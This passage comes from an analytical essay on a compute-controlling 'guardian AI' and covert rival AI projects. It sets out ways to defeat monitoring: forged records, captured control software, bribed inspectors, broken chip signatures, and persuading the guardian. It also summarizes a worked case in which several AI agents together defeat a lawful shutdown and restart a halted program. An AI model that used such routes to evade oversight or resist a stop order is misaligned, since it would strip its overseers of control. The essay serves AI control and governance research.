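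Those conclusions shorten the delay in the model by different amounts. Suppose people had believed that a frontier model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that r was 3. They would have expected a rival with sixteen chips to need 6.7 years. Correcting the training compute to 10^26 FLOP shortens the delay by one year. If r is 6, the delay falls by a further 2.2 years, to 3.5. The finding about the rate of progress is therefore worse for a guardian than the finding about training compute, but it is also less certain, because Kaplan did not publish an estimate of r.

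Vladimir Nesov replies that the damage depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If only models as strong as Fable 5.0 are dangerous, a rival would still need the 10^26 FLOP that he thinks such a model takes with the newest methods. He also guesses that Anthropic's next big training run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

This is a good defense of the limit on small clusters, since sixteen H100s would need centuries to perform 10^26 FLOP. It doesn't help Plan A much, because the covert project in that plan could perform Nesov's 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. That project always had enough chips to train a model like today's best, and the disclosure only raises the number of such models it could train each year from about twenty to about sixty.

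The disclosure does more to weaken Plan A's reason for expecting slow progress. Plan A argues that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have very little of it. If algorithms have contributed more than compute, as Kaplan says, having 200 times fewer chips may matter less, at least to a project that can copy other people's methods instead of discovering its own.

Plan A would publish those methods. If 80% of progress came from algorithms and data instead of half, the share reaching a covert project would rise from 38% to about 56%. Plan A deliberately shifts progress toward compute, which could make the industry's past mix a poor guide. But companies would also have to publish what they had already discovered in secret, so a covert project would receive years of Anthropic's and OpenAI's efficiency gains almost at once. The disclosure is therefore a stronger argument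 against Plan A's openness than against its tracking of chips.

If r is 10, a run of 10^24 FLOP today is as good as a run of 10^26 was two years ago, so the training that the MIRI treaty allows under supervision may already produce quite capable models. Governments could lower the limit. The treaty would also stop companies from publishing the methods behind the savings, so the disclosure weakens the treaty less than Plan A, as long as the research ban holds and the companies keep their secrets.

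In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. A limit on loss would avoid the main weakness of a compute threshold, which has to be lowered each time training needs less compute. Kaplan welcomes the idea but says that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. A guardian could use such limits in data centers it can inspect. A hidden project would not report its loss, so the guardian still needs an estimate of r when dealing with one.

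### Holding still or advancing

Plan A and the MIRI treaty prescribe opposite courses for the law-abiding world while hidden projects continue. A guardian AI faces the same choice about itself. Nobody has worked this out for a guardian, so this section draws an inference from the two plans. The inference should hold as long as a hidden rival's progress depends on its chips and methods, whoever is trying to stop it.

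If the guardian does not change, its intelligence and the compute threshold stay fixed while hidden rivals improve. A rival with sixteen H100s would stay below the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP for ten years only if its r averaged less than about 1.9. For the limit to hold for Goertzel's 200 years, r would have to average less than 1.03, which allows a total gain of only 500-fold. Estimates of past progress range from roughly a 500-fold gain in ten years to the same gain in eighteen months.

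Algorithms can't improve forever, and progress might stop before reaching 500-fold, though Carlsmith's estimates for the human brain suggest it might not.

Pausing also makes a modest hidden project more important. A covert project with 100,000 chips would barely matter in Plan A's world of 200 million chips, but if everyone else had dismantled theirs, it would be the most powerful AI project on Earth. However, its AI would have no robot factories or large data centers to take over, and building them would be hard to hide. In Plan A's world, a hidden AI that became smarter than its rivals would already have an automated economy to take over.

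*Introducing Plan A* gives further reasons not to wait. One is that agreements decay. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another is that once ordinary university hardware can train a dangerous AI, an agreement between parties who don't trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few small supercomputers.

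Limiting compute to delay a hidden project can also slow safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh limits on compute a 50% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 95% for a well-run Plan A and 20% for no slowdown. These are one person's guesses. The explanation for the 50% is that the regulator cannot tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, and so restricts both. A guardian with a low capability cap could easily have the same problem.

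The guardian could instead keep advancing. If it improved only by using more chips while a rival improved its algorithms, the guardian would have to multiply its compute by r each year to keep the same lead. In Plan A, the world expands its compute about 10,000-fold between 2029 and 2040, or 2.3-fold a year. That would be enough if the rival's r were 2, but not if it were 3. At an r of 3, the guardian would need 59,000 times as many chips after ten years.

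The guardian could adopt new algorithms itself and so need less hardware to keep up, but some of those algorithms would leak. Inspectors would also have to account for a larger share of chips as the total grows. To be sure that nobody has hidden 8,000 H100-equivalents, they would have to trace 99.96% of the world's chips if the total were 22 million H100-equivalents, and 99.996% if it were 200 million.

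Either way, the guardian's intelligence would have to rise, and the capability cap exists because nobody knows how far it can rise safely. In Plan A, governments stop raising their limit for several years at about the level of the most gifted humans, while AI systems work on making the next step safe. Projects that aren't hidden also stop becoming more capable during those years. Plan A accepts this because it expects any covert project to be far behind by then and easier to find.

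A guardian could build up a large lead, stop at its cap, and use the time to help people find a safe successor. In the simple model, a 200-fold lead in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, lasts about five years if the rival's effective compute triples each year (r = 3) and about thirteen if it grows by half each year (r = 1.5). If the safe successor isn't ready by then, the guardian has to raise its cap before anyone knows that this is safe, or let the rival catch up. It would also have to guess when the rival would catch up, because it cannot see the rival's chips or methods.

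## Attacks on the control system and the intelligence it still needs

A rival that hides from a guardian AI has to make do with few chips, but one that takes over part of the guardian's own system could have many, in buildings that already have power, cooling and a permit. For example, if it secretly used 1% of a monitored data center with a million H100s, it would have 10,000 chips. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find has about that many, but satellite images of the monitored data center would show nothing unusual.

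### Records, software, chips and people

| Target | What the guardian would wrongly believe | What could expose the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chips and sales | No chips are missing | A physical count, or another company's figures |
| Control software | Its orders and licenses are taking effect | Power meters that the software does not control |
| Declared chips | They are doing the work their owner declared | Repeating a random sample of the work elsewhere |
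| Inspectors, operators and officials | Their reports are honest | A second inspector, or rewards for informants |

The checks in the last column take little intelligence, because each compares two accounts of the same thing. They fail if the rival controls both accounts. To hide a thousand missing chips, the rival might need false entries at the packager, the server maker and the data center, plus an inspector willing to miscount. If all three companies copied their figures from one database, a single false entry might be enough.

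Control software is a more valuable target than any one set of records, because the software that issues licenses affects every chip, while a false record misleads the guardian about only some of them. A rival that captured this software could keep its own chips running while everyone else's stopped.

A rival could afford to bribe inspectors. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million, so a bribe of several million dollars would be small by comparison. The guardian could respond by choosing inspectors at random. If it picked two from a pool of 200 for each visit, and a rival had bribed ten of them, the chance that both inspectors had been bribed would be only about one in 440. The rival would also have risked exposure each time it offered a bribe.

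A rival could try to persuade the guardian itself. Goertzel wants his AI Nanny to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals, because nobody can specify those goals precisely. But a more intelligent rival could use this openness to argue the Nanny out of enforcing a rule. A Nanny that ignored all arguments would be stuck with its designers' mistakes. A compromise would be to let a good argument trigger a review by people and keep the rule in force until they decide.

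### Compute-sovereignty capture

Control can also fail without anyone breaking a rule. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), independent researchers Sahoo and Shenk describe how AI agents that each act only within their permissions could together defeat a lawful order to stop. They define capture as a state in which the authorities can no longer perform some essential function, such as stopping a class of AI work, and have no independent way to restore it. The authorities may still have their legal powers, and may even own the chips.

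This could happen by accident when reasonable policies conflict, through data that one agent leaves behind and another later uses, or because agents deliberately resist. People or the company that runs the data center could also cause it on purpose. The paper's worked example covers only the accidental case.

In that case, a government has given AI agents extra powers during an emergency and has just stopped a high-risk AI program. Five agents run the infrastructure:

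- A planning agent can mark a program as critical.
- A cloud scheduler can also mark programs as critical, and can create standby copies of them.
- A cyber-defense agent can flag people who are not on the emergency command roster.
- An identity agent can log out flagged people and extend emergency roles.
- A continuity controller restarts critical programs that have stopped.

None of the five can undo the stop alone, but two combinations can. In one, the scheduler marks the program as critical and makes a standby copy. The stop covers only copies registered when it was ordered, so the continuity controller can start the new one. In the other, the planning agent marks the program as critical and the cyber-defense agent flags the official who ordered the stop. The flag voids the order, and the controller restarts the original. The official record still shows the stop in force.

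Ten of the 31 possible groups of agents can defeat the stop. Four offices each approve one of the emergency powers. No single power is dangerous, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are. An office that reviewed only its own agent or power, starting from normal conditions, would find nothing wrong.

Officials with independent monitoring and a separate login could see the program running and stop it again, but the controller could then restart it. To stop it for good, officials must either remove the controller's power to restart it before or when they stop it, or keep the stop order in a record that no agent can change. If they rely on the record, the controller must also refuse restarts whenever it cannot reach that record, which would delay legitimate programs too.

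Sahoo and Shenk argue that a chokepoint can turn into a dependency. Governments use cloud companies and their records to observe and stop AI. As AI agents take over running these systems, a record keeper may become the only source of facts that nobody else can check, and a company that could enforce government orders may become able to refuse them.

Sahoo and Shenk rely on logic worked out by hand, with no code or experiment, and show only a precursor of capture. One of the two combinations depends on an invented rule that flagging an official voids that official's orders. The other resembles common data center software, which automatically restores services that have stopped.

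The paper does not discuss guardian AIs, but its reasoning should apply to one because the result depends on which permissions exist, not on how clever the agents are. A guardian could be the authority whose order fails. It and its helper programs could also be the infrastructure that people can no longer stop. Both become more likely the longer the guardian stays in office. In the paper's worked case, a flag left over from a routine audit lets two agents do what previously took three. Over 200 years, a guardian would accumulate many old flags, exceptions and emergency roles unless they expired.

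### Why remote checks depend on cryptography

Most remote checks on chips, including the location check, rely on digital signatures. The chip signs with its secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. To forge a signature, a rival would normally have to calculate the secret key from the public one, which would take impossibly long by any known method.

Digital signatures suit a guardian with a capability cap very well, because a simple program can check a signature that a far more intelligent opponent cannot forge. But this protection depends on the opponent not discovering a faster way to forge signatures. If it did, a reply to a location check would still show that something nearby had answered, but not that the chip had. A signed statement of what a chip had run would prove nothing. Forged license renewals would be worse, since they could keep forbidden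 chips running, and one broken licensing key might affect every chip that accepted it.

Physical inspections and power readings do not need signatures. The network taps described earlier store hashes, which rely on different mathematics, so a way to forge signatures would not necessarily affect the hashes either.

### What AI found in 2026

AI systems have started to find weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other is on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

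RSA, an older kind of signature, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys and so forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

Anthropic's results of November 30 concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards agency NIST has based new standards, including ML-DSA for digital signatures, on lattices with extra algebraic structure because these lattices are meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm that exploits the extra structure.

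The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the algorithm. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each structured block. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, so making the blocks larger adds less security than they believed. But ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and gains strength by using more blocks. Even against its smallest version, the attack needs far more than 2^1000 (about 10^301) quantum operations. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards.

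Lattices without the extra structure are a slower alternative. Anthropic found no better attack on them, and some of its results strengthen the case for using them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organizations that already use the standards to change nothing for now. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and it urged everyone to move to them faster.

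The unpublished findings may matter more. On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials have not said which systems are affected, and Soghoian (2026) complains about this in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

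In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from the accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of many common signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, suspects the same, partly because the makers of Chrome and Firefox are moving away from one such curve, P-256. He doesn't know how much an attack would cost. No official has confirmed either inference.

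### What this means for monitoring chips

The published results change very little for chip monitoring. They give no reason to distrust a system using ML-DSA or 2048-bit RSA, though one using 1024-bit RSA would need replacing. They do not help a rival hide a building or lower its power use.

A break in 256-bit elliptic curves would matter if the monitored chips used them, because keys held in hardware can be hard to upgrade. Garrett gives the example of TPMs, small security chips in ordinary computers. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256. If an AI chip supported only one scheme and that scheme failed, the guardian would have to stop trusting location reports from that chip model and send inspectors, possibly to check millions of chips.

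A rival might be able to extract keys from chips without any new mathematics. Garrett guesses that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If an AI chip's key cost $30,000 to extract, roughly the price of an H100, a rival would pay about double for each chip it could move unnoticed. Buyers of smuggled chips already pay up to twice the manufacturer's price. But extraction requires getting hold of each chip, while a mathematical weakness could expose every key of the same type.

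Each location check uses a new random number, so a key broken next year cannot change the result of a check made today. A signed log is more vulnerable because auditors may read it much later. Anyone who had broken the key by then could have replaced the log with a false one undetected, unless the guardian had kept its own hash of the original.

CIRG recommends combining cryptographic schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one of them. A guardian meant to last for generations would need both. However, a rival would want to capture the update system that can replace a chip's cryptography.

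The guardian would also need to know when to replace a cryptographic scheme. The companies whose AI found these weaknesses disclosed them, but a rival with a better AI could keep its discovery secret. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that cryptographers must keep reassessing their confidence in existing schemes as AI improves. A guardian with plenty of chips could run many attacks on its own cryptography, but it might never think of the one that works.

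### Judgments that resources cannot make

A guardian that controls chips must still make decisions that require understanding. Narrow systems, human experts or redundancy could take over part of this work. Nobody has tested them in a guardian, so the table's ratings are inferences from how each works elsewhere.

| Judgment | Narrow systems | Human experts | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a new route to dangerous AI | Poor, because they learn from known examples | Probably the best help, until AI research outpaces them | Useful if reviewers think differently |
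| Deciding where to look | Good at ranking familiar signs | Good with tips and odd cases | Good, especially with random inspections |
| Resetting thresholds | Can apply a formula | Needed to choose its numbers | Shows how far estimates differ |
| Noticing deception | Good at finding contradictions | Useful, but a rival may persuade or bribe them | Strong if the evidence comes from separate sources |

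A new route to dangerous AI is the hardest of these. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) write that one way AI could suddenly become powerful is through a conceptual breakthrough that lets it run on far less hardware. A detector trained to recognize today's training runs might miss such a system. Experts might miss it too, since they disagree about whether a new paradigm is coming.

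On monitored chips, the guardian could allow only approved methods, as in the code reviews that Scher describes. A serious drawback is that this would also block new kinds of medical research, engineering and safety work until somebody had reviewed them.

Choosing which sites to inspect takes less intelligence, because a rival cannot predict a random choice. If the guardian inspected a random 100 of 10,000 listed sites each month, each site would have a 1% monthly chance of inspection, however clever its owner. A rival with ten listed sites would have about a 70% chance of at least one inspection within a year. But someone has to compile the list, and random inspections cannot find a site that nobody thought to include.

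How far a compute threshold must fall each year depends on how quickly training methods improve. A limit of 10^24 FLOP that fell tenfold every year would reach 10^15 after nine years, which is one second of work for one H100. If it fell threefold a year, it would still be about 5 × 10^19. A guardian that always assumed the fastest plausible progress would soon have to ban nearly all computing. Experts could help by training models with the best public methods each year and measuring how much compute they needed, but they would miss whatever a covert project had discovered.

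Redundant monitors help most against deception, but only if they have different weaknesses. Using separate designers does not guarantee that. Sahoo and Shenk cite a 1986 experiment in which separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The guardian's designers could also test it by planting false records to see whether it noticed them, but passing would show only that it could catch deceivers about as clever as its designers.

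A guardian could ask a more capable AI for advice on all four judgments. It would then need some way to tell whether the adviser was deceiving it.

### A monopoly on compute as a prize

Concentrating the world's compute under one guardian would create an extremely valuable target for theft. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that advanced AI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whoever controls it. The warning seems to apply even more strongly to a captured guardian, although they were not writing about one, because the thief would get both a powerful AI and the chips that everyone else needs to compete.

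Goertzel answers the objection that a Nanny might become a dictator by arguing that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with selfish ones. That may be true of the Nanny, but a person who captured it could have any motive. Sahoo and Shenk point out that AI agents can remain perfectly obedient to a faction after the lawful authorities have lost control of them.

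A faction might even control the guardian from the start. Goertzel accepts that installing a Nanny would require either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or a single party acting on its own. In the second case, that party would already own the guardian and wouldn't need to steal it.

A thief who captured chips would need more than chips to rule a country, however. Sahoo and Shenk stress that a coup also needs officials who comply and people willing to use force. During Turkey's attempted coup in 2016, for example, the government kept channels through which it could dispute the plotters' claim that their victory was inevitable. These obstacles are reassuring if the thief wants to rule a country, but less so if the thief wants to train the AI that the guardian was built to prevent.

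A monopoly is dangerous even if nobody steals it, because one faulty update could stop most of the world's AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy also expect advanced AI to become harder to replace as people come to rely on it, even if it is no longer obedient. If people noticed the guardian's mistakes after fifty years, they might no longer be able to do without it.

### What it costs to divide control

The obvious remedy is to divide control, for instance by requiring several governments to approve each shutdown. The table assumes that five parties hold keys, a rival has an independent 5% chance of controlling each party, and each party answers a request after a random delay averaging one hour.

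| Approvals needed for a shutdown | Chance that the rival can force one | Chance that the rival can block one | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.00003% | 12 minutes |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% | 47 minutes |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% | 2 hours 17 minutes |

(The waits assume exponentially distributed delays.)

Requiring unanimous approval makes the switch very hard to misuse, but also slow to use and fairly easy to block. At 40% utilization, a million H100s reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, in 42 minutes. A shutdown would usually happen within that time if it needed one approval, but usually not if it needed five. If officials waited until the next day to decide, the chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

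The guardian could use different rules for different actions. For example, any one party could pause a data center for six hours, three could extend the pause, and all five would have to agree to change the guardian's goals or put its chips to a new use. This would allow a fast response to emergencies, and a thief would still need all five approvals to redirect the guardian or its chips. But letting one party order a pause alone would cause more false alarms. If each party wrongly paused a given data center once in ten years, it would be wrongly paused every two years on average.

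Sahoo and Shenk suggest a similar design, in which ordinary operations stay integrated but simple, independent systems hold the powers to verify, revoke and recover. But five governments that logged in through the same identity system would not be truly independent, because a rival could target them all by attacking that system.

Dividing permissions can also hide dangerous combinations. In the worked case, each dangerous pair of emergency powers came from two different offices, and neither office would have seen the combination by reviewing its own powers. Giving permissions to more agents does not reduce what they can do together unless the rules depend on who is acting. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from approving a request that depends on a change it made itself.

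Someone therefore has to check the combinations of agents, and each additional agent roughly doubles the number of combinations. Five agents form 31 possible groups, and thirty form more than a billion. A guardian with plenty of compute but limited intelligence would be well suited to searching through them, provided that someone gave it a complete and accurate list of each agent's permissions.
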